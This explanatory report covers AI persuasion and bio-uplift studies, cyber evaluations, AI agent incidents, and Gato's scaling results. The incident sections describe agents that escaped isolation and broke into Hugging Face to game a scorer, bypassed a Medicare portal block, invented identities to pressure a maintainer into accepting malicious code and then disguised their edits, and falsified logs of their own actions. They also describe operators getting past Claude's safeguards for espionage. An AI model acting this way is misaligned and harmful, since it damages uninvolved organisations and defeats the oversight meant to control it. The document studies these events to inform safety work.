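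These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, typically ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they then gave.

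### Decisions, payments and handwork

Text may be enough when the last step is a decision or a payment, as in the persuasion experiments, where the task ended once someone changed their mind or pressed a button to donate. The evidence for this is recent and rests on thousands of conversations. In the laboratory, people still had to do skilled handwork after they got an answer. The evidence on that kind of work is older and weaker, and its main result depends on nine people who finished.

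The persuasion results may not carry over to more serious decisions. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is easy, especially to a well-known charity, and someone who does so might still refuse to hand over their savings. The participants had also agreed to sit through the conversation for pay. Outside a study, most people would close the window, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people can matter more than persuading them once they are reached. The models also did not compete with a friend or a family doctor, whom people already trust.

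How much the fading matters depends on the purpose. A campaign that wins voters over in spring may have lost most of them by autumn, but a scammer needs the victim to stay convinced only until the payment goes through. Cost also favours the models. The study's canvassers earned £140 an hour and could talk to only one person at a time, whereas a model can hold many conversations at once.

Anyone reassured by the laboratory result has to explain why it should still hold for newer models, which seem to give better advice, and has to assume that a beginner must do the laboratory work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 worked out the details of more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory in Boston carried them out. Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs the laboratory, now lets scientists submit a procedure in plain language,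 according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. But people chose the project's goal and set its limits, and a company that carries out such requests is in a good position to notice a suspicious one.

The trial also spared participants some difficulties a criminal would face. It provided an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so they never had to buy materials in secret or combine the steps into one process. Experienced scientists may also find AI useless at the bench. In a 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, cited by R&D World, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and only 1% in the laboratory. A survey of opinions can't measure uplift, but these results are some evidence against a large hidden benefit from the models of that time.

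Skilled people may be a greater worry than beginners, because they could use a model just for the parts they don't know. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had banned working scientists in five cases because their use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company regards the cases as evidence of what its models can do, but it can't say that the scientists meant any harm.

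## Cyber tests and incidents in which models acted through text

In the laboratory and persuasion trials, a model's answer had no effect until a person acted on it. An agent doesn't need that person, because a program carries out what the model writes. Suppose the job is to find out why a company's website is slow. The model writes a short command that asks the server for a list of running programs, receives the list as text and perhaps writes another command that stops one of them. If $x_t$ is the text after $t$ rounds, $a_t$ the command that the model writes next and $o_t$ the computer's output, then

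$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + o_t,$$

where the plus signs mean that one piece of text follows another. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or uses up its budget.

A model doesn't need a body to carry out this loop. Administrators already run most servers by typing commands remotely, and a server executes a command the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

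The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called "The Last Ones" to measure how far agents can get with this loop. It imitates a company's network, and the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine, using a standard collection of security tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

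No model had completed the whole attack before spring 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview then finished 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and then 3 of 10 in AISI's next round of results.

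In the same round, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would still get at least six of the nine successes with probability

$$\sum_{x=6}^{9}\frac{\binom{10}{x}\binom{10}{9-x}}{\binom{20}{9}} \approx 18\%.$$

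The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence of progress. Stronger evidence is that the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's other practice network, in 3 of 10 attempts. That network focuses on industrial control systems, and the earlier version had got stuck in the network's ordinary computers. The success rate per step may have improved only slightly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and no errors were repaired, a model would need to get 96.3% of steps right to finish 30% of attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%.

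AISI also uses a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, rated at 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so these tasks can no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

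Practice networks are easier to attack than many real ones. In "The Last Ones", the agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once it has access. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, came to a similar conclusion about a later model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved all of Irregular's individual network-attack challenges, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, barely above Sol's 51%, and had no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular still thinks that attackers who used Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

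### An attack that people ordered

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated over the next ten days and published its findings in November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group had used the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got into a handful of the targets, where the agent collected passwords, copied private data and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations, but did not name them publicly. The public doesn't know what the group did with the data.

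Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. One person could therefore oversee several intrusions at once. The group relied mostly on security programs that anyone can download, so Claude seems to have contributed labour more than new techniques.

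Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It may not be a large one, since an attacker can test a password by trying it, which is easier than looking up a court case to see whether it was invented.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

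The argument that text can do harm depends on someone or something supplying a harmful purpose. The spies did so, but in three cases from the summer of 2026, agents attacked organisations or people that nobody had told them to attack, while doing some other task.

One of these tasks was to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures online as part of an internal test when the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to later documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's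 Medicare breach*, the agent also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server.

The Australian government didn't notice the break-in. OpenAI found it in a review of old agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August, but did not tell the agency responsible until 10 September. OpenAI's message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it a day and a half later. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The break-in's main known consequence is the work of a forensic investigation and a government review.

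Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that the hack could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that spies' successful targets included government agencies, but those spies were people using an agent.

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, went much further. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but they reached it and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

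Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but the company did not know whose. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, and it reported the attack to the police. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the intrusion the next day. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

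After agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their task, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve. They had worked out the answers by a shortcut but expected the automatic scorer to check their method, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer.

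*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the scorer in fact made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. The records show agents writing in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Most of those that found the message board during the attack took part anyway, but some refused.

AISI had its own incident later that month while comparing two practice networks, on which it ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to secretly add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. When someone publicly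 challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI is not sure when, or to what extent, the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people instead of characters in an exercise. Models have persuaded people very effectively in trials, but here the agent needed to convince someone whose job was to check the code.

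### How much the circumstances explain

Critics can point out that these agents worked in unusual conditions. The conditions differed from case to case:

| Case | Internet access | Safeguards | Faults in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | The operators used it on purpose | On, but the operators got around them | None, since this was not a test |
| Medicare portal | Part of the task | Weaker than in public models | None reported |
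| Hugging Face | OpenAI had tried to prevent it | Reduced for the test | Some tasks had no solution |
| AISI's runs | AISI allowed it | Filters for cyberattacks off | Some instructions were wrong |

All four cases involved agents with tools, so none of them shows that a model that only answers questions in a chat window can break into anything. But the models themselves produced only text, and customers can buy software that turns that text into action, such as the commercial product the spies used. OpenAI tried to deny its agents internet access during ExploitGym, and they got it anyway. A developer who relies on a restricted connection has to make sure the model can't get around the restriction.

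Faulty tests explain some of the behaviour. The best example is another case, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August. Irregular had instructed a model to attack a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The model had been given access by mistake, and the target's name matched that of a real website. The model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. The incident shows that the model could exploit a basic weakness, but provides little evidence of what it would do if it were clear that the site was real.

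At AISI, wrong instructions led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But AISI also saw agents go beyond the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. The Medicare agent had a routine research question, and nobody has reported an error in its instructions. Ordinary businesses also make mistakes when they set up software, and they will sometimes give an agent a job that can't be done. Breaking into other people's systems is no less dangerous when an agent does it in response to such a mistake.

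After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made these measurements itself, knowing what to look for, but they suggest that ordinary ChatGPT users would see far less of this behaviour.

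Safeguards did not stop the espionage campaign before it had reached several targets, though. They also depend on whoever runs the model, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without monitoring. OpenAI expects such models to reach comparable abilities soon. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

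No one has reported physical damage in any of the four cases. The known harm is stolen data, exposed credentials and the time people spent on repairs and investigations. Data theft can do serious harm. A 2024 cyberattack on MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration, according to Cyprus Mail. None of the four cases led to harm on that scale. The closest evidence that a model could cause physical damage is the "Cooling Tower" result, but it is weak evidence about a real power station because the practice network was undefended.

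### How quickly anyone noticed

The argument for catastrophe also depends on defenders reacting too late, and the record is mixed. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours over a weekend. The company detected and stopped them early the next week, and has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day. The maintainer in AISI's case caught the malicious code before it did damage. AISI admits that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on a person being alert.

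OpenAI was slower, although it had the agents' own records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In July, the company's incident-response leaders dealt with a related failure but did not understand what the messages meant.

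### What incident reports cannot show

An incident report can prove that something is possible, but measuring how often it happens requires a count of all the runs in which it could have happened. In AISI's count, nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates depend on the setting. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

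OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in a hundred million ended like this, a billion runs would produce ten break-ins. At this scale, even a very low rate per run can mean regular incidents. The review could find only what its methods could recognise, so the true number of incidents may be higher.

Outsiders learn mostly what the companies choose to examine and publish. OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues also looked at some earlier material, but they had six days on the premises and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, though they state that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important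 to their conclusions. The raw records were not fully reliable either, because in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

Developers also have mixed motives. A report about a dangerous model can damage a company's reputation or expose it to legal claims, but it can also advertise the model's capabilities. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the Australian government is considering whether the Medicare break-in was a crime. Companies that expect prosecution may become more careful with their agents, but also less willing to search old records for break-ins that nobody else has noticed.

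The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents beyond these four across the major AI companies, and that it wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst. In a September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic used 37 designations like the one it had given the espionage group. These designations don't correspond one-to-one with cyberattacks, and better detection could account for some of the growth in their number.

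Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and no developer can see attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Their victims may notice an intrusion but be unable to tell that a model was involved. Even Hugging Face, which recognised an agent at work and had a log of its actions, could not identify the model until OpenAI came forward.

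## Gato and its own scaling results

The agents that broke into computers needed no body, because a server executes typed commands. A robot arm instead takes numbers, such as a speed in each direction. Google DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, produces both words and such numbers. It has 1.18 billion weights and learned 604 tasks at once. The company knew of no earlier network of this type that had learned hundreds of language, vision and control tasks with a single set of weights. It also trained two smaller versions to test whether performance improves with size.

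### One sequence for words, pictures and movements

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so everything it receives must become part of one sequence of tokens. A program gives each text token a number from 0 to 31,999. It also cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and orders them left to right, top to bottom. A small network then converts each square into the same kind of internal representation as a word. Button presses are already whole numbers.

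Joint readings, such as an angle or a speed, take more work because they can have any value. The program first squeezes a reading $x$ into the range from −1 to 1 with the formula

$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100\,|x| + 1)}{\log(100 \times 256 + 1)},$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ is the sign of $x$. If a joint's speed is 5, the result is $\log 501 / \log 25{,}601 \approx 0.612$. The program then divides the range into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0. The value 0.612 falls into bin 825, and adding 32,000 gives token 32,825, which can't be confused with a piece of text. Because of the logarithm, small readings keep more detail than large ones. Near 5, each bin covers a difference of about 0.1, and near 100 it covers about 2. Motor commands already lie between −1 and 1, so they skip the formula.

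For each moment of a recording, the sequence contains what the robot or player observed, then a separator, then the action it took. If each time step has $k$ text tokens, $m$ image squares, $n$ other readings and $A$ action tokens, then $T$ steps need

$$L = T\,(k + m + n + 1 + A)$$

tokens, where the 1 is the separator. Gato can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, which is very little for a robot. The stacking robot has two cameras with images of 128 by 128 pixels, so the pictures alone take 128 tokens per step. Google DeepMind gives the real robot's recordings as about 980 million tokens in 15,700 episodes of 400 steps, or about 156 tokens per step. Only six complete steps fit into 1,024 tokens. At 20 steps per second, that is 0.3 seconds of an attempt that lasts 20.

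### Training and prompting

Most of Gato's training data came from other AI programs. For each Atari game, for example, the researchers trained a separate program by trial and error over 200 million steps and recorded some of its play. They found it effective to train Gato only on episodes that scored at least 80% of what the expert program could sustain. Text and images, such as web pages and captioned photos, made up 14.7% of the training sequences.

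Gato learned from all of this by imitation. Its training lowered the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)},\ldots,s_{l-1}^{(b)}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $b$ indexes the sequences in a batch, and $s_l^{(b)}$ is the token at position $l$ of sequence $b$. The factor $m(b,l)$ is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. This factor is the only difference from the ordinary loss of a language model. It leaves predictions of the next camera image or joint reading out of the loss, so nothing in Gato's training directly rewards it for predicting the result of a movement.

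Many tasks look the same at the start. For example, a robot arm above three blocks could be about to stack any of them. The researchers therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with an extract from another recording of the same task. Half of these extracts came from the end of a recording, which often showed the goal. To run Gato, the researchers prompted it with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. A program then added the first observation, Gato produced an action, the robot or game carried it out, and the cycle repeated.

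The prompt seems to have identified the task for Gato without teaching it much. According to Google DeepMind, different kinds of prompt led to very similar results, and early tests found no significant benefit from prompts in unfamiliar environments. Gato's short context window is a likely reason. On the real robot, the researchers had to cut the context further, to 1 (presumably a single time step), to make the model fast enough, which left no room for a demonstration.

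### Scores on familiar tasks

Gato reached more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of its 604 tasks. On this scale 0% means random actions and 100% means the expert program for that task, with scores averaged over 50 attempts. The total of 604 flatters neither side much, but it is an odd denominator, because it includes eight collections of text and images that have no expert score. More importantly, 254 of the remaining 596 tasks are levels of a single 3D game world, DM Lab. Gato did very well there and much worse in some other places:

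| Environment | Tasks | Average score, as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions on a grid) | 46 | 93.2% |
| DM Lab (3D game world) | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0% |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies), with exact readings | 30 | 63.6% |
| DM Control Suite, with images only | 28 | 26.3% |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9% |

Gato averages about 65% across the 12 simulated environments that Google DeepMind lists, counting each environment equally. On the DM Control Suite, it did far better with exact readings than with pictures, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in vision.

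Gato played some Atari games well despite its low average. It scored at least as high as an average person on 23 games and more than twice as high on 11. The expert programs were often far better than people, so Gato could score well above the human level and still reach only a small fraction of the expert's score.

Gato's language was weak even for 2022. Its replies in conversation were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong, even in the examples the researchers picked by hand for publication. It also wrote three captions for each of several photos, and those for one photo described a man biting a kite on a construction site, a big truck, and a truck with a kite painted on the back. Plain text made up only 6.7% of Gato's training sequences, so a model of the same size trained only on text would probably have done better.

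### A new stacking task

The most impressive result came from a real robot arm. All of Gato's stacking data had shown a red block going onto a blue one. Over 2 hours and 45 minutes, the researchers used a 3D mouse to steer the arm through 500 demonstrations of a new task, putting blue on green. After they fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations, it succeeded in 60% of attempts. A model trained from random weights on only the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes put it on the green one, but almost never made a stable stack.

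This comparison shows that Gato's earlier training helped, but it can't separate the effect of training on text and Atari games from the effect of training on stacking. Gato had trained on about 387,000 simulated and 15,000 real stacking episodes, while the other model had trained on none. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on the same stacking episodes and nothing else.

Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison in simulation, on a related test with unfamiliar block shapes and a smaller network of 364 million weights. The version trained only on stacking did best overall. A version trained only on the DM Control Suite beat the one trained on everything, both without fine-tuning and with a lot of it. The researchers concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to robot tasks. Most of the 60% may therefore come from practice with blocks.

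### Three sizes

Google DeepMind trained networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the larger ones did consistently better after equal amounts of training data. The researchers averaged the scores within each environment and then across environments, so that DM Lab's 254 levels did not dominate the overall score.

The researchers also fine-tuned all three sizes on simulated stacking with new shapes. The larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt, and the smallest was clearly worst. The middle one got worse when it had only one demonstration to learn from.

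These are real improvements, but three points can't determine how far a curve continues. Suppose that the three networks had scored 45%, 55% and 60%. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) With $r$ as the size relative to the smallest network, both of these formulas fit the scores to within about one point:

$$45.4 + 5.6\,\ln r \qquad\text{and}\qquad 71.1 - 26.1\,r^{-0.316}.$$

For a network 100 times the size of Gato, the logarithmic formula predicts 86%, while the other predicts 69% and never exceeds 71.1%. The second formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit these three points exactly whether or not it is right. Researchers would need to test more sizes over a wider range to tell the two formulas apart. Gato is only about 15 times as large as its smallest version, whereas GPT-3, at 175 billion weights, is almost 150 times as large as Gato.

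Each model size also had only one full training run. The tests used tasks from the training data, so improvement may just mean that a larger network can store more skills. Language-model researchers can often track progress by measuring the loss on text the model hasn't seen. This didn't work for Gato, because its loss on held-out data did not correlate well with its performance on held-out tasks.

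### Four held-out tasks

Does practice on hundreds of tasks help with a new one? Google DeepMind removed four tasks from the training data to find out. It then fine-tuned networks with different earlier training on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of each task. The results below compare the effects of that earlier training, or pretraining, with starting from random weights:

| Held-out task | Pretraining on everything | Pretraining on the same environment only | Pretraining on text and images only |
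|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assemble parts with a simulated arm | Best, by a smaller margin | Second best | Harmful |
| Collect apples in the right order | No clear advantage over DM Lab alone | Close to the maximum | Helpful |
| Atari boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

In boxing, the network that started from random weights seemed to do better than the others. The researchers suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. The apple task is in DM Lab, where the images look fairly natural, so training on photos may have helped. The pole and assembly tasks don't use images.

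Playing devil's advocate in *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), Oliver Sourbut argued that training on related tasks makes fine-tuning fast, while training on unrelated tasks does little or hinders it. He asked for many more held-out tasks, including some from outside the environments Gato had trained on. He also wanted versions trained without images, to check whether text contributed anything by itself.

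A bigger gap in the experiment is that the researchers ran all these tests with the 364-million-weight network, to save computation. People who believe in scale expect this kind of transfer to grow with size, and tests at one size can't show whether it does. The comparison of three sizes on simulated stacking can't show this either, because it didn't vary the training data.

### The limit that imitation sets

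Even a perfect imitator has a limit. Suppose that the experts choose action $a$ in situation $h$ with probability $\pi(a \mid h)$, and the model does so with probability $p_\theta(a \mid h)$. The average loss on an action is then

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\log p_\theta(a \mid h) = H(\pi) + D(\pi \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The quantity $H(\pi)$ measures how unpredictable the experts are, and Gato's training cannot change it. The quantity $D(\pi\,\|\,p_\theta)$ measures how far the model is from copying them, and it is zero for a perfect copy. A larger network can reduce only this distance, so unlimited size would make Gato act exactly like its teachers, including their mistakes.

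Google DeepMind came close to this limit when it trained another network of Gato's full size on the 51 Atari games alone. The network beat the average person on 44 of them. On the other seven, the expert programs it learned from had also scored below the human average, so it had no better play to copy.

A model trained by imitation can still slightly outperform the system it imitates. When the researchers fine-tuned Gato on recordings of a stacking program, it matched that program after 10 episodes and surpassed it after 100 or 1,000. During fine-tuning, they gave the network a measure of each episode's success, which allows a model to aim for the better ones. Leaving out bad episodes has a similar effect. But both methods depend on good behaviour already being in the data, so they can't supply a technique that none of the demonstrations used.

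Trial and error can get around this limit, and the researchers noted that Gato could in principle learn that way too. Language models now do so in mathematics and programming, but it is harder for a physical robot because each trial takes time and can break something.

Imitation also needs recordings of observations paired with actions, and the researchers pointed out that the internet has no collection of these comparable to its text. They hoped that future models might learn from ordinary video, which is plentiful but usually doesn't record which buttons or motors produced the movements. Until that works, someone has to train an expert program or demonstrate the task by hand for most new skills.

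### The dispute of 2022

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, declared on Twitter in May 2022 that the game was over and that what remained was a matter of scale. His list of remaining work included better memory, faster models and new kinds of data, as well as more weights. At the end of the Gato paper, Google DeepMind similarly predicted that performance would increase on all tasks, including dialogue, with more weights, data and computation. It concluded that scaling up and refining the same basic approach could produce a useful general-purpose agent.

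The writer Gwern had expected performance to keep rising with size, but he still found it shocking when it did. He also concluded that size makes it easier for one network to learn many tasks at once. Researchers had long struggled to train one network on several Atari games, because learning one game made it worse at others. Less than four years before Gato, getting a single network to play 57 of them at a mediocre level took careful engineering. Gato learned Atari, robot control, captioning and chat together in about the simplest way possible, and the tasks barely seemed to interfere. It did this with little more than a billion weights, so a larger network should have room for many more skills and might start to connect them.

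The results support Gwern only partly. The network that trained on Atari alone beat average people on 44 games, and Gato, at the same size, equalled or beat them on 23. Sharing a network with other tasks evidently made Gato worse at Atari. Interference between tasks may not explain all of the difference, because the two sets of Atari games supplied only about a fifth of Gato's training sequences. More training or a larger network might have closed the gap.

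Critics thought Gato was many separate skills in one file, like an online folder with an expert program for each task and a short script that picks the right one. Sourbut guessed that the network works a little like this inside, recognising the type of task from the format of the input and then handling each type more or less separately. He suggested testing this by checking how early in the network a simple classifier can identify the task. He also pointed out that DQN, a decade-old method, had learned Atari games without demonstrations, using a separate network of roughly a million weights for each game. Fifty-one of these networks would together have less than a tenth of Gato's weights.

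Gwern replied that the folder has disadvantages too. The original experts may no longer exist, may be people, or may be programs that are too slow to run. Some robot experts work only in simulation because they depend on exact positions that aren't available to a real robot. A network that copies their actions from camera images can work without those positions.

A folder of separate programs would also never help with a task that none of its programs can do, and this is where the predictions differ most. If de Freitas was right, larger versions should need fewer demonstrations of a new task, and perhaps eventually none. Gwern's view implies that adding tasks will continue to take few extra resources and that the benefits of sharing across tasks will appear as the network grows. The critics expected a new skill to depend mainly on closely related practice, with text and unrelated games adding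 little. People who stressed the limit of imitation predicted that scores would level off near the demonstrators' own, however large the network became.

Gato's results best match the critics' view on transfer, though transfer was tested at only one model size. Oriol Vinyals, a co-author who advised on the project, conceded in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals* that Gato was less proficient than its teachers and that the team had not quite seen text and Atari reinforce each other. He thought they might do so with scale, or with better ways of presenting the data, such as telling the model in words that it is about to play an Atari game. To settle the question, researchers would have to train networks of several sizes with and without the unrelated data, and measure whether that data helps larger networks more on new tasks.

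### The larger version

Gato was deliberately kept small, and The Decoder gives the robot's response time as the main reason. Gato had 1.18 billion weights, compared with 70 billion for Chinchilla and 540 billion for PaLM, two of Google's language models from the same year. The robot arm needs a command every 0.05 seconds, and Gato took about 0.06 seconds to produce one. If that time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a network as large as GPT-3 would need about nine seconds for each movement on the same hardware, assuming it fit in memory. A developer could train a large network and then teach a smaller one to copy it, but the robot would gain only the abilities that the smaller network managed to learn.

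In mid-2022 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Gato was "just the beginning". According to an excerpt Gwern posted, he added that Gato could be scaled up massively and that the company was already doing so. In the forum discussion *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*, one forecaster expected the scaled-up model to have between 5 and 50 billion weights, and another expected between 50 and 200 billion. Both thought it at least 80% likely that the model would still play unfamiliar Atari games worse than people do.

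It is unclear what became of this larger version. A later commenter on the same page was highly confident that it would be Gemini, the family of models that Google was then about to release, but offered no evidence. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* reports that Google DeepMind has since used Gemini in SIMA 2, an agent that acts in several 3D game worlds. This use connects Gemini with Gato's goal but doesn't show that Gemini is the larger version of Gato.

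Vinyals said that researchers don't know how to transfer a trained network's weights to a bigger one, so a larger Gato would have had to learn everything from scratch. His colleagues had avoided this problem with Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images. They kept the 70 billion weights of Chinchilla fixed and added about 10 billion new ones for vision, so Flamingo began with everything Chinchilla had learned from text. Many later robot models also start from a network already trained on language and images, whereas Gato had to learn these along with everything else.

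## Scaling studies of robot models since Gato

Gato started from random weights, but most robot models since 2023 start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from text and images on the web. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work to produce a vision-language-action model. The network can recognise a charger and a socket before this training, so the scarce robot data mainly has to teach it how to move.

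### From web pages to movements

Google DeepMind's RT-2 set the pattern for later robot models in 2023. Its developers trained a vision-language model on web data and robot recordings together, and wrote the movements as tokens, much as in Gato. The robot could then follow new and fairly abstract instructions, but, as Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Precision*, its physical skill still depended on its robot recordings. In the same year, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from many kinds of robot and found that data from one robot could help another. OpenVLA, a freely available model with 7 billion weights, was released in 2024. In its developers' tests it beat a version of RT-2 with 55 billion weights, an early sign that performance didn't depend on size alone.

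RT-2 and OpenVLA output a movement one token at a time. Many newer models add a smaller network, the action head, which produces a whole series of commands at once. Such a series is called a chunk. A common way to train the action head is flow matching. It takes a recorded chunk $A$ and some random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes them:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. The action head takes as input the mixture and what the larger network extracted from the camera images, and learns to predict the direction $A - \epsilon$ from the noise to the movement. To generate commands, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in four or five steps. The commands can take any value, whereas Gato chose each value from 1,024 bins.

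### Slow planners and fast controllers

Chunks loosen the limit that reaction time set on Gato's size. If the robot executes $f$ commands per second and the model needs $L$ seconds to produce a chunk of $H$ commands, the robot can keep moving as long as

$$L \le \frac{H}{f}.$$

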